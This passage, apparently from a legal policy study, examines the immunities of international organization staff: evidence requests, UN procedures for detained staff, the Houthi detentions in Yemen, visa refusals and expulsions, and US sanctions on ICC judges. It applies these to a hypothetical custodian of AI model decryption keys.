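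The draft agreement between the UN and the International Criminal Court that Szasz and Ingadottir examined would have made similar arrangements routine. The UN would cooperate when the Court wanted an official to testify, and would release her from her duty of confidentiality if necessary. In return, the Secretary-General could ask the Court to protect the witness, keep documents confidential and safeguard UN operations. With the Court's permission, he could also send someone to assist her while she testified. A custodian could negotiate the same terms with its host state, preferably before anyone needs them.

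Written answers give the organization more control. Its lawyers can check each answer before sending it, and the official never has to decide on the spot whether a question goes too far. That control also makes the answers less useful to a court, because the other side cannot ask a follow-up question or see the witness hesitate. Written answers work best for simple facts, such as the date on which a custodian received a file.

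An organization that cooperates should state in its covering letter that it is not waiving any immunity. *Wallace* suggests this is unnecessary, at least if the organization's treaty resembles the World Bank's. But the decision binds only Canadian courts, and judges elsewhere may agree with Nordheimer.

### Evidence of crime

Critics object that these rules allow organizations to withhold evidence of serious crimes. Civitas Maxima's *The UN does not deliver justice itself* gives the example of UNITAD, a team that the UN Security Council created in 2017, at Iraq's request, to investigate crimes by the Islamic State. The team interviewed victims, exhumed mass graves and built case files, but refused on principle to give evidence to Iraqi courts that might impose the death penalty. Iraq asked the Council not to renew the team's mandate, and it closed in 2024. Its evidence had not contributed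 significantly to trials in Iraq, and the victims it had interviewed saw little result.

The objection is also strong when the organization may be protecting itself. Parton believed that the inquiry was shielding Annan. As Secretary-General, Annan could waive the immunity of UN staff, so the person the documents could hurt most had a formal say over whether Congress could demand them. Volcker had reasons for wanting confidentiality, and fear for witnesses is a good one, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the UN was protecting them or Annan.

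Defenders reply that without these protections, whistleblowers would be less willing to come forward, since any defence lawyer could obtain their names, and organizations would keep their findings to themselves. There is some evidence for the second point. While appealing Nordheimer's order, the World Bank cut back its referrals to every law enforcement agency. But it was also trying to persuade a higher court that the order was harmful, so this may not show what it would have done in the long run.

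Steptoe suggests a compromise in which staff would keep their immunity only if they had acted in good faith, and a clear rule would provide that an organization waives its immunity when it deliberately gives information to a government. Kaiser opposes letting national courts limit the inviolability of archives at all, and thinks organizations should prevent unfairness by cooperating properly. Both have an interest in the answer, because Steptoe's lawyers advise companies that the Bank may investigate, and Kaiser works for the European Central Bank, whose archives are also inviolable. Her position protects organizations better, but it relies on them to use the privilege reasonably, and a court cannot check whether they do. An organization could let an independent reviewer read the disputed files and check this, without giving any government control over the files.

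A custodian could respond to subpoenas more easily if it kept its records separate from its keys. If someone used a released model to commit a crime, prosecutors would have good reason to ask who had approved the release and what warnings the staff had received. Logs and minutes can contain this information, and the custodian could usually hand over copies safely. Prosecutors would rarely need a working key to prove who had used it.

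## Arrest and detention of staff

An organization that receives a subpoena usually has days or weeks to object before anyone has to testify. When police arrest one of its officials, they can start questioning her within the hour, possibly before the organization knows where she is. The UN has a procedure for finding her and claiming her immunity, but it depends on cooperation from whoever is holding her. In Yemen, the Houthi authorities have held dozens of UN employees for months or years and have largely not cooperated.

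### The UN's procedure

The basic text is the United Nations' *Notification de l'arrestation ou de la detention de fonctionnaires* (1982), an instruction to all staff of the UN Secretariat. When there is reason to think a government has arrested a staff member, the security officer at the duty station must tell headquarters by the fastest means available (cable, radio or telephone). The rule covers local and international staff and their close relatives. The officer must also contact the foreign ministry immediately to ask what happened and to arrange an urgent visit. The officer's report should give the charges, the authority that ordered the arrest, and whether the staff member has a lawyer, but it must not be delayed because some details are missing. Nobody may talk to the press without headquarters' approval.

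The UN's visit to a detained staff member comes before any decision on immunity. The Secretary-General cannot tell whether an act was official without knowing what happened, and the instruction treats a meeting with the detainee as the only adequate way to find out. The UN therefore claims a right to visit even if the stated reason for the arrest seems unrelated to the staff member's work. Otherwise a government could keep the UN out by choosing an unrelated charge.

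The UN also claims the right to know the charges, to help her find a lawyer, and to take part in the court case if its interests are at stake. It derives these rights from the Charter and from the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on injuries to UN staff. Articles V and VI of the General Convention do not mention them, so a government that reads the Convention narrowly may dispute them.

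The UN's lawyers and the Secretary-General then decide how to respond. If the act was private, an ordinary official has no immunity, and her own state takes the lead in protecting her, although the UN can still help her find a lawyer. If the act was official, the Secretary-General either waives her immunity or asserts it and asks for her release. Under the instruction, this decision is his alone, which goes further than the ICJ's later opinion on Cumaraswamy.

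The UN Security Management System's *Security Policy Manual* has a 2012 chapter on arrests that adds practical steps. If there are concerns about the detainee's welfare, UN staff should try to bring a doctor, and they should keep asking for access until the authorities grant it. Security officers must not decide the detainee's legal status themselves, because UN organizations are covered by different treaties. The procedure also applies, as far as possible, when somebody other than the host government is holding the detainee.

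After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American authorities visited or interviewed several UN employees in New York without arresting them. Salim (2002), in *Staff Safety and Security*, told staff who had concerns about such a visit to send the UN's lawyers a detailed statement. If the lawyers found that the authorities had acted improperly, they would complain to the US mission.

UN offices have not always followed these rules. According to the UN's published case summaries, its internal tribunal found that the Economic Commission for Africa, in Ethiopia, had ignored the arrest procedure and failed to protect an employee's immunity. In another case, UN security officers in Nairobi had secretly prompted the Kenyan police to detain and charge a colleague. The tribunal ruled this unlawful because the Secretary-General had not waived the colleague's immunity. A custodian might need the police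 urgently if it caught a key-holder stealing a model, so its head should be able to issue a waiver within hours.

### Damage before a hearing

A judge can rule on immunity only after someone has claimed it and the government has had a chance to reply. In Akay's case that took more than eight months. Police usually search people when they arrest them, so they may have an official's phone, laptop and access card before her lawyer hears of the case. Her work files are inviolable, but if the police copy them, the organization cannot check later whether every copy has been deleted.

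Interrogators can produce evidence against a detained official's immunity. If she confesses to spying, the government can argue that her acts were private, and that the confession is a compelling reason to set aside the Secretary-General's finding that they were official. International law forbids courts to rely on a statement made under torture, except as evidence against the torturer. But she would have to persuade a judge that she was tortured, possibly without having seen a doctor or a lawyer.

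Detention also puts pressure on people who are not detained. A custodian that would otherwise refuse a court order for a key might hesitate if refusing kept a sick colleague in prison. Other employees whose cooperation the government needs might hesitate for the same reason.

### The detentions in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and hold much of the north. The internationally recognized government controls much of the south and east. The Houthis arrested UN staff in 2021 and 2023, and began a much larger campaign of arrests on 31 May 2024. In the first raids, they detained 13 UN employees and at least 50 people from civil society organizations, according to findings Human Rights Watch (2026) published jointly with Amnesty International. Further arrests followed in 2025.

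In February 2026 the Houthis were holding at least 73 UN staff, all Yemeni. The number was still 73 in June, when Guldogan (2026) reported an appeal by the Secretary-General, António Guterres. In October the Houthis released a World Food Programme employee and then Sami al-Kalabi, who worked for the UN's envoy to Yemen. At the end of that month the UN announced that another detainee had died. This left 70 serving and five former employees in detention, according to The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff after employee dies*. On 25 November, Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026) put the number at around 70. Worldwide, governments and armed groups were holding 118 UN staff in March, according to JURIST's *UN chief says continued detention of 118 UN staffers across globe violates international law* (2026).

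Many of the detainees never saw a warrant, and some disappeared for months before the Houthis admitted holding them. Relatives told Human Rights Watch and Amnesty that some had confessed to espionage under torture or threats of torture. One detainee, Ali al-Mudhwahi, was a doctor who consulted for UNICEF and advised the Houthis' own health ministry. His wife said his captors had tried to make him say that vaccines were "nothing but espionage tools". In November the Houthis broadcast a video of another UN employee making what the UN called a "visibly forced statement", according to Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns Houthi video of detained staff 'forced statement'* (2026).

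Between 18 August and early October 2026, the Houthis sent at least eight detainees to prosecutors in Sanaa. Two were UN employees, one was a UN consultant and five had worked for other organizations. The charges, espionage and aiding the enemy, can both carry the death penalty. Al-Kalabi, who has cancer, was one of the eight and has since been released.

Two UN employees are publicly known to have died in Houthi custody. Ahmed Ba'alawi of the World Food Programme died in February 2025, 18 days after his arrest. Mohammed al-Shami, who worked for the UN human rights office, had been detained since 6 June 2024. His family learned of his death on 30 October 2026, more than a month after it happened, and the Houthis gave no cause. Two weeks later, the UN was still asking for his body (Reuters, *UN rights chief demands Houthis return body of Yemeni staff member*). He was buried in Sanaa on 30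 November (Xinhua, *UN Security Council condemns death of staffer in Houthi detention*, 2026).

The UN claims that all its personnel, including Yemenis, are legally immune from legal process for their official acts. Yemen joined the General Convention in 1963, and the Mazilu opinion confirms that the immunity applies in an official's own country. Arab News' *Security Council condemns death of UN rights worker in Houthi jail* reports that the Houthis accuse the people they arrested in June 2024 of belonging to an "American-Israeli spy network", which the UN denies. The Houthis have also accused humanitarian organizations of using aid work as cover for intelligence gathering. The Times of Israel's *UN says staff member died in Houthi custody* notes that they offered no evidence for this.

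Some of the accusations support the UN's claim. Prosecutors allege that the detainees' humanitarian and human rights work had "hidden and malicious goals", and they questioned one detainee, the consultant Labib Shayef, about programmes on gender and peace. If the alleged crime is the work itself, it is hard to argue that the acts were private. A UN consultant such as al-Mudhwahi may also count as an expert on mission, in which case his arrest was unlawful whatever the charge.

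Foreign staff have generally fared better. In October 2025 the Houthis raided a UN compound in Sanaa and held 12 foreign employees there. The 12 then left on a UN plane. The Houthis also released five Yemenis detained in the same raid, but not those they had arrested earlier. A former UN employee told The New Arab that UN security rules provide for evacuating foreign staff, but extend this to local staff only in very exceptional circumstances. The imbalance extends beyond Yemen. In 2017, the United Nations' *Staff Union Calls for End to Arbitrary Arrest, Detention* reported that local employees made up 94 percent of the cases in which authorities had arrested or detained UN personnel.

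### Zintan and Natanz

In June 2012, four employees of the International Criminal Court went to Zintan, in western Libya, to see Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the country's former ruler. The Court wanted to try him, but a local militia was holding him. Melinda Taylor, an Australian lawyer, was there to represent him. On 7 June the militia detained her, her Lebanese interpreter Helene Assaf, and two colleagues from Russia and Spain. Libyan officials seized Taylor's papers and accused her of trying to give Gaddafi a coded letter from a fugitive former aide.

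Libya had not joined the Court, but a Security Council resolution required it to cooperate fully, and the Court insisted that its staff had immunity. Exchanging documents with a client is an ordinary part of a defence lawyer's job, so whether Taylor had acted in her official capacity depended on what the letter contained and whether she knew its contents. The Court could not easily establish either while she was in detention.

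Negotiations secured their release before any court had ruled on this. Australia's foreign minister, Bob Carr, flew to Tripoli. On 22 June the Court published a statement regretting any events that had caused Libya concern, and promised to investigate. Its president, Sang-Hyun Song, travelled to Zintan, and all four left Libya on 2 July, after 25 days. The papers stayed in Libya, and in 2013 the Court's judges asked Libya to return the originals and destroy any copies. In December 2014 the judges found that Libya had done neither, and reported this to the Security Council.

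The other, much shorter incident began on 28 October 2019, when Iran refused to let an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said she had set off an explosives alarm at the entrance. Diplomats in Vienna said Iran had also held her briefly and taken her travel documents. The IAEA rejected Iran's account and called it unacceptable to stop an inspector from leaving the country. She went home, but Iran cancelled her accreditation. Neither side publicly explained what led Iran to let her leave.

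IAEA inspectors have stronger protection than ordinary UN officials. The agency's own immunity treaty gives officials working as inspectors the additional protections of experts on mission, including immunity from arrest, as far as they need them for their work. Iran could therefore refuse to accept the inspector, as its agreement with the agency allows, but it had little legal basis for detaining her, even if it sincerely believed the alarm. Similarly, a government with a genuine security concern about a key-holder may be able to address it by sending her home instead of detaining her.

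### Disputing immunity and ignoring it

Turkey and Tunisia claimed that the charges against Akay and Kartas fell outside their UN work. Libya and Iran gave reasons for treating their visitors as security threats. Even if these claims are weak or dishonest, the organization can respond to them by supplying a job description, asking a judge to apply the presumption from the Cumaraswamy opinion, or offering a limited waiver. If the dispute concerns the General Convention, the UN may also be able to ask the ICJ for a binding opinion.

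The Houthis' espionage charge seems to rest on the argument that spying is not part of a UN official's functions. American prosecutors made that argument successfully against Gubitchev and Enger, but those men had lawyers and public hearings, and the UN did not claim that they had been doing its work. The UN does claim immunity for its staff in Yemen. It had no information about al-Shami's condition during more than two years in custody, and the eight people facing prosecution have not had adequate access to lawyers.

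A useful test is whether the government would let the organization challenge the detention. If it allows a visit, names the charge and lets a court hear the immunity claim first, it is disputing how far the immunity extends. A government that hides the detainee is ignoring the immunity, even if it later produces a charge. Some cases fall in between, and a government can shift from one approach to the other. Turkey sent the UN legal arguments but ignored an international judge's order to release Akay.

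The legal procedures are also designed for disputes between the UN and a state. Lawyers disagree about how far a state's treaties bind an armed movement that controls its territory. The ICJ could in theory give an opinion on a dispute between the UN and Yemen, but the recognized government agrees that the Houthis should release the staff, so there is no dispute to settle. A custodian should therefore consider who might control its host city in ten years, as well as which treaties the present government has signed.

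### Protest, negotiation and withdrawal

A protest is easy to make and records that the UN has not accepted the arrest, but it rarely seems to free anyone by itself. The Security Council demanded the immediate release of all the detainees in Yemen on 1 December 2026, after years of similar appeals. In November, Farhan Haq, a UN spokesman, had conceded that appeals to the Council and to influential countries had not produced "the results we needed". Publicity can also backfire. A journalist who follows the detentions told The New Arab that the Houthis had withheld al-Shami's body and refused an autopsy because they were angry that news of his death had leaked.

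Negotiation has a better record, particularly when a foreign government takes up the case.

| Detainee | Time in detention | What came before release |
|---|---|---|
| Four ICC employees, Libya, 2012 | 25 days | Pressure from their governments, a statement of regret and a visit by the Court's president |
| IAEA inspector, Iran, 2019 | Brief | Not made public |
| Akram al-Akhali, Yemeni-Dutch employee of the Dutch embassy, Yemen, 2025 | About ten months | Dutch diplomacy with help from Oman |
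| Lana Shukri Kattaw, Jordanian deputy head of UNICEF's Yemen office, 2025 | Days | Intervention by Jordan |
| Sami al-Kalabi, Yemeni employee of the UN envoy's office, 2026 | Over two years | Not made public, though he needed cancer treatment |

These cases suggest that a second nationality can help more than a strong immunity claim, but there are only a few of them, and governments may have made undisclosed concessions. Al-Akhali worked for an embassy and could not claim UN immunity, but he was Dutch as well as Yemeni, and the Netherlands negotiated for him. Most of the Yemeni staff have no second government to negotiate for them.

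Concessions can also encourage more arrests. The UN's 2012 hostage policy, since revised, ruled out ransoms and substantial concessions for this reason. It defined hostage-taking to include detaining someone to force an organization to do something, so it could apply to a government that held a key-holder until the custodian released a model. A statement of regret like the ICC's is a much smaller concession than handing over a key, but it can make the official look guilty.

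Withdrawing staff puts pressure on a government only if it wants the organization to stay. In February 2025 the UN paused its work in the Houthi stronghold of Saada after further arrests there, and that September it moved its chief coordinator's office from Sanaa to Aden. Neither step led to a general release. Critics accuse the UN of putting its aid operations ahead of its employees, but a full withdrawal would cut off civilians who face famine and leave the detainees behind. A custodian of decryption keys could close an office without depriving anyone of food, but the host government might have little reason to want it to stay.

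Other states can punish the people responsible. On 24 November 2026 Britain froze the assets of four Houthi officials, including the interior minister, a judge and a prosecutor, and banned them from travelling to the UK, according to Israel National News' *UK escalates pressure on Iran-backed Houthis with sweeping sanctions*. Britain cited the treatment of detainees in general. Such sanctions matter more to officials who keep money or family abroad.

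### The 1994 convention and claims for reparation

The 1994 Convention on the Safety of United Nations and Associated Personnel addresses detention more directly than the General Convention does. Under Article 8, anyone who detains UN personnel on duty whose identity is clear must not interrogate them and must release them promptly, unless a status-of-forces agreement provides otherwise. States that join the Convention must also prosecute or extradite people who kidnap UN personnel. The ban on interrogation would be especially valuable to staff who hold decryption keys, because with it Article 8 protects what they know as well as their liberty.

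However, the convention mainly covers peacekeeping and similar operations. It covers other UN work only if the Security Council or the General Assembly declares an exceptional risk, and neither had done so by 2005. That year, states adopted a protocol to extend the convention to emergency humanitarian aid and some peacebuilding work, but far fewer states have joined the protocol than the convention. Neither text would cover an independent custodian, so its founders would have to write a similar ban on interrogation into their own treaty.

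After a detention, the UN can claim reparation from the state responsible for its own losses and the victim's. The ICJ confirmed this in its 1949 opinion and held that the UN could claim even against a non-member state or the victim's own state. In 1950 Israel paid the UN $54,628 over the death of Folke Bernadotte, the mediator whose assassination had led to the opinion. But the UN cannot sue a state at the ICJ, so it usually has to negotiate payment or persuade the state to accept arbitration.

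A claim over the detentions in Yemen would also be difficult because a state is not normally responsible for what a rebel movement does. If the Houthis became Yemen's government, however, the state would generally be responsible under international law for their earlier acts. The UN therefore has reason to keep careful records now, even though it has no prospect of payment yet. A custodian whose key-holder had given up a key under interrogation would also struggle to calculate its loss, because the damage would depend on what the government later did with the model.

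## Visa refusals, expulsions and financial sanctions

A government can hurt an official by refusing her a visa, ordering her to leave or freezing her bank account, all of which take far less effort than seizing and guarding detainees, as the Houthis did. Functional immunity mostly fails to stop these measures because it restrains only legal process. A consul who refuses her a visa is not trying her over her work or compelling her to do anything. A finance ministry that freezes her account gives its orders to the bank and requires nothing of her.

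Protection therefore has to come from other rules. The rules on entry are fairly detailed, the rules on expulsion are disputed, and hardly any rules deal with financial sanctions against individual officials. Visa refusals and expulsions would mainly help a government that wanted to block a release, because they keep a key-holder away from her work. Sanctions could also help to force a release, since the government can offer to lift them.

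### Entry to the UN in New York

The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States has the best-known entry rules. Section 11 forbids federal, state and local authorities to impose "any impediments" on people travelling to or from the headquarters district. Section 11 covers UN officials and delegates of member states, the families of both, experts on mission, accredited journalists, recognized non-governmental organizations and anyone else the UN invites on official business.

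Under Section 12, these rules apply regardless of relations between the United States and the visitor's government. Section 13(a) requires the United States to grant visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", and bars it from using its immigration laws to interfere with the journey.

Congress attached a condition when it approved the agreement in August 1947. Section 6 of its joint resolution says that nothing in the agreement weakens the right of the United States to protect its own security, or to fully control the entry of foreigners anywhere outside the headquarters district, its immediate vicinity and the routes to it. According to The Indian Express, Washington has claimed that it can deny visas for reasons of security, terrorism and foreign policy.

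The UN's lawyers rejected this in 1953 and again in 1988, arguing that the agreement itself contains no security exception. The UN's position is stronger on foreign policy, because Section 12 deals with it directly. Security is a harder question, but even the joint resolution may give Washington less power than Washington claims. It can be read as letting the United States confine a visitor to the area around the UN, but not exclude him altogether.

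The United States often limits where visitors can travel. In September 2026, during a war with Iran, it gave Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and the core of his delegation visas to attend the General Assembly, but it restricted their travel and banned them from buying certain American products.

In August 2025 the US State Department revoked the visas of Palestinian officials, and Mahmoud Abbas, president of the Palestinian Authority, had to address the General Assembly by video. On 16 September 2026 the department again refused visas to a high-level Palestinian delegation. The department's reasons included the authority's legal action against Israel at two international courts and its payments to prisoners' families (Lee 2026, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*). The next day the General Assembly voted to let Abbas speak in a recorded message.

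Palestine is a non-voting UN observer, so Abbas was not a member state's delegate, but he could still rely on the clause covering people the UN invites. The reasons given in 2026 also fit the security exception poorly, since none of them suggests that he would have been dangerous in New York.

Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had a simpler claim because Russia is a member. He planned to attend a Security Council meeting on 26 May 2026 about upholding the UN Charter, but Russia's ambassador said that Washington had not issued him a visa despite repeated requests. The State Department did not respond to questions about him, according to *Russia says US did not grant visa for official* in The Straits Times. A UN spokesman said only that the organization expected the host country to issue visas to everyone who needed to take part in the UN's work.

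Abbas and Alimov were delegates, not UN staff, but their cases matter for staff because Section 11 protects both groups in the same words and the UN has the same remedy for both. Under Section 21, either side can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the president of the ICJ chooses.

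The UN came closest to using Section 21, the arbitration clause, in 1988, after Congress passed a law to close the observer mission of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The US government saw no point in arbitration, so the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the United States had to take part. The Court answered unanimously that it did. No tribunal sat, because an American judge then ruled that the law did not apply to the mission, and the government did not appeal.

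Later that year the State Department refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, whom it accused of supporting terrorism. The General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. Since 2019 the Assembly has urged the Secretary-General to consider arbitration for prolonged visa disputes, but no Section 21 tribunal is known to have decided one.

Timing explains part of this. In 1988 the ICJ ruled in less than two months, which is very fast, but it decided only that the dispute had to go to arbitration. A diplomat who learns in May that he cannot attend a meeting that week gains nothing from a ruling the following year. The UN can at least let him speak by video. A custodian whose release procedure requires the key-holder to be in the building cannot let him take part remotely unless it allows the key to leave the building.

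### Refusals to staff

Section 18 of the General Convention exempts UN officials from immigration restrictions, and Section 25 requires states to deal quickly with visa applications from officials who carry a UN travel document and a certificate that they are travelling on UN business. The UN interprets the Convention to mean that a state party cannot keep out an official whom the Secretary-General has posted there. The exemption would do very little for an official who needs to enter if the state could still refuse them. For that reason, a government would have only a weak argument that an exemption from the ordinary rules for foreigners does not oblige it to accept every individual.

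Israel joined the Convention in 1949 but has nevertheless used visas and residence permits against senior UN staff. In December 2023 it said it would revoke the visa of Lynn Hastings, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for the Palestinian territories, whom it accused of bias. In July 2025 its foreign minister ordered officials not to renew the permit of Jonathan Whittall, who ran the UN humanitarian office in those territories and had strongly criticized Israel's conduct in Gaza. Non-renewal requires no charge, hearing or arrest, because the government only has to let the permit expire.

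A host can also admit staff but treat them differently depending on their nationality. In 1985 the United States began to restrict private travel by UN employees from the Soviet Union and several other countries. The Secretary-General protested. A custodian with key-holders from rival powers should expect its host to want similar restrictions.

In April 2019 the United States revoked the visa of Fatou Bensouda, then prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), while she was seeking permission to investigate alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including some by Americans. The ICC is not a UN body, and no treaty required the United States to admit her for the Court's own business. She could still travel to meetings at the UN, where she counted as an invited guest. An independent custodian's staff would be in much the same position in any country that had not joined the custodian's treaty.

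Some treaties give states a say over individual staff. Iran's agreement with the IAEA does, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it. However, standard agreements of this kind let the agency's board take up repeated refusals that impede inspections.

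The IAEA can usually send another inspector, although the replacement may know the plants less well. A custodian cannot replace a key-holder as easily unless it has prepared someone in advance, so giving states a right to object would be more dangerous in the custodian's treaty. If the founders had to grant that right, they could require a state to object before the appointment rather than on the day of a release.

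### Ethiopia's expulsion of seven officials

On 30 September 2021, during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia declared seven senior UN officials *persona non grata* and gave them 72 hours to leave. Five worked in humanitarian coordination, one led the UNICEF office and one monitored human rights. The government accused them of meddling in its internal affairs.

The power to declare someone *persona non grata* comes from diplomatic law. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state can reject another state's diplomat at any time without giving reasons. The sending state must then recall him or end his functions. If it does not, the receiving state can stop recognizing him as a diplomat.

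The UN has long denied that this power extends to its officials. No state sends them, and under Article 100 of the Charter they answer only to the organization. A government that could remove UN officials by declaration would in effect help choose the organization's staff. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 6 October that Ethiopia had no right to expel the seven and was violating international law.

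Ethiopia's ambassador replied that his country had no legal obligation to justify its decision, but he alleged, among other things, that the officials had inflated the number of people in need by a million and helped the Tigrayan side. Guterres spoke again, saying that he had twice asked the prime minister to send any evidence of bias so that the UN could investigate. He asked for a copy of any document that Ethiopia had already given to the UN about any of the seven officials.

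Other treaties support the UN's position. The 1947 convention on the specialized agencies bars states from expelling officials for what they do in an official capacity. It allows expulsion for abuse in their private activities, but only if the foreign minister approves after consulting the head of the agency. Section 13(b) of the New York headquarters agreement similarly requires the Secretary of State to consult the Secretary-General before approving proceedings against a UN staff member, and allows the Secretary-General to appear on that person's behalf. The General Convention, which Ethiopia had joined, has no clause on expulsion. It would be odd if that omission gave states more power over UN officials than the 1947 convention gives them over the staff of agencies such as the World Health Organization.

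Ethiopia's best argument was territorial, since the UN works in a country with that country's consent. The ICJ accepted this in 2025 when it discussed the UN's presence in Israel. But consenting to an organization's presence is different from approving each employee, and Ethiopia wanted to expel seven UN employees while keeping the UN's food aid.

All seven officials left the country while the UN continued to insist that their expulsion had no legal effect. The UN could not protect them there from a government that wanted them gone, and staying might have put them in danger.

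The UN decides what happens to the jobs of officials whom a government expels. After Somalia declared the UN envoy Nicholas Haysom unwelcome in January 2019, Secretary-General Guterres expressed regret but agreed within days to appoint a successor. When Sudan declared Volker Perthes unwelcome in June 2023, the UN kept him as its envoy, and he worked from outside the country until he resigned that September. Keeping an expelled official in the job gives the government less of what it wants. An official who holds decryption keys would also need the means to work from abroad.

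Expulsion at least takes a key-holder out of reach of the host state's police, who can no longer question her. The key is also safe from them, provided that she has left it in a protected place or taken it with her safely. But if her own government wants the key, sending her home may put her within that government's reach.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Sanctions can affect someone who never enters the country that imposes them. On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorized sanctions on foreigners involved in the ICC's efforts to investigate, arrest or prosecute Americans and certain allied nationals without their countries' consent. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block foreign property after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary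 threat.

The second US sanctions campaign has gone much further than the first. In 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned Bensouda and one of her colleagues, and President Joe Biden lifted those sanctions the next year.

| Date | People and bodies listed |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Karim Khan, then the ICC's prosecutor |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Bossa, Ibáñez Carranza, Alapini-Gansou and Hohler |
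| 9 July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur |
| 20 August 2025 | Judges Prost and Guillou, and both deputy prosecutors |
| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights organizations |
| 18 December 2025 | Judges Lordkipanidze and Damdin |
| August 2026 | The ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | The ICC itself |

The dates up to December 2025 come from *Expert Declaration of Harold Hongju Koh in Support of Plaintiffs* (2026), a statement by a former chief lawyer of the State Department. The August 2026 listings left half of the ICC's 18 judges under sanctions, according to Just Security. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* describes the listing of the court itself as part of a campaign to dismantle it "brick by brick".

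A listing freezes whatever the listed person owns in the United States or keeps with an American company anywhere. It also forbids Americans to provide that person with funds, goods or services, and anyone who breaks the ban risks up to 20 years in prison. Foreigners who give the listed person substantial help risk being listed themselves. Justice Initiative's *Complaint* (2026), filed for three of the judges, describes these rules. The Justice Initiative, a legal organization funded by George Soros's Open Society Foundations, represents one of the three, Kimberly Prost.

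Most of these restrictions do not bind foreign banks, but many foreign banks rely on American banks to move dollars. Al-Monitor's *World Court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026) reports that the sanctions make even routine transactions very hard for the judges because of banks' ties to the United States. A bank in Paris will often drop a sanctioned customer without anyone in Washington asking it to, because it loses only a few euros in fees and keeping her might endanger its access to dollars.

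The order also bars the listed people and their immediate families from entering the United States. It extends the entry ban to anyone the Secretary of State identifies as an employee or agent of the ICC, listed or not.

### Life on the list

Prost, a Canadian, lost the use of her credit cards almost at once. She can pay only in cash outside the European Union and Canada, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges sue Trump admin in NY court over sanctions*, and Amazon, Google and Expedia have restricted or closed her accounts. Solomy Balungi Bossa, from Uganda, can no longer open her personal Google email. Both women's New York bank accounts are now frozen.

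Reine Alapini-Gansou, a judge from Benin who lives in The Hague, can no longer use her credit card from a French bank, and her health insurer has stopped paying claims. She feels less safe, so she is driven to court and visits her home in Benin less often. Her son has given up his plan to study law in the United States. Justice Initiative's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) takes these details from the judges' own statements, but they fit what reporters have found. Newsday describes similar losses and says that Khan's bank closed his accounts and Microsoft cancelled his ICC email address. Microsoft has denied stopping service to the ICC as a whole.

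Despite these measures, a judge can still read files and sign rulings, and the three say they have carried on. The sanctions are meant to make the job so hard on judges personally that they consider their own interests when they decide a case. It is hard to measure whether this has worked, because a judge who has given in has good reason to hide it, and there is no record of lawyers who decide not to apply to the ICC.

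### The American case and the ICC's reply

The Trump administration argues that the ICC has no authority over Americans or Israelis because neither country has joined the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. When the administration sanctioned Prost and three colleagues in August 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying to prosecute people "without the consent of either nation" and promised to protect American troops, according to Daily Sabah's *ICC condemns new US sanctions as France voices outrage* (2025). In a fact sheet, the White House called the ICC's powers "unaccountable" and complained that the court restrains democracies such as Israel while failing to hold Iran to account.

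The judges' lawyers answer that jurisdiction depends on where a crime took place as well as on who committed it. Afghanistan and Palestine have both joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC can try crimes committed there, whatever the suspect's nationality. Similarly, a tourist who commits a robbery in Kabul can be tried under Afghan law even though his own country never agreed to it. The United States has long rejected this reasoning for its own soldiers, but it supported the ICC's investigation of Russians in Ukraine, although Russia, like the United States, has not joined the Statute.

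When the United States listed the ICC as an institution, the court called the step an attempt to obstruct justice and intimidate those who work with it. The court said it would not be deterred, but that it could not stand alone and needed its 125 member states to act.

Even a sound objection to the ICC's jurisdiction would not settle whether a government may punish the judges. Functional immunity does not depend on whether an official's decision was correct. If it did, every government that lost a case could claim immunity had lapsed. The better argument for the United States is that freezing a foreigner's account is not legal process, so immunity does not apply.

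The judges' position is stronger than Param Cumaraswamy's was in one respect. Malaysia's courts doubted that he had spoken in his official capacity, whereas the State Department said it listed Alapini-Gansou because of a ruling she had made as a judge. Nobody disputes that the ruling was an official act, so the only question is what a government may do to her for it.

### The New York lawsuit

Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou sued in New York on 24 June 2026. Their lawyers raised immunity as a reason to read IEEPA narrowly rather than as a separate claim. American courts avoid reading a statute to authorize breaches of international law if it can reasonably mean something else. The lawyers argued that customary international law requires even non-members to respect the immunities of an organization as widely supported as the ICC, and that Congress therefore could not have meant IEEPA to allow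 sanctions on ICC judges.

They had to rely on custom because no treaty was available. The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and in 2002 told the UN that it did not intend to become a party. It has not joined the 2002 agreement on the ICC's immunities either, and no president has designated the ICC under the International Organizations Immunities Act. Koh also cites the UN Charter, but Article 105 covers only the UN, and the ICC's cooperation agreement with the UN does not make the court a UN body.

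The evidence for the customary rule is thin. The brief cites a 1985 Dutch judgment about the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and a 1993 Swiss judgment about the Arab League. In each, a court recognized the immunity of an organization that its country had not joined. But both organizations had a presence in the country concerned, and both cases were about whether a court could hear a dispute, not about sanctions. The brief also quotes an American appeals court on an organization's immunity "from the jurisdiction of a member state", which offers little support for immunity from a state that is not a member.

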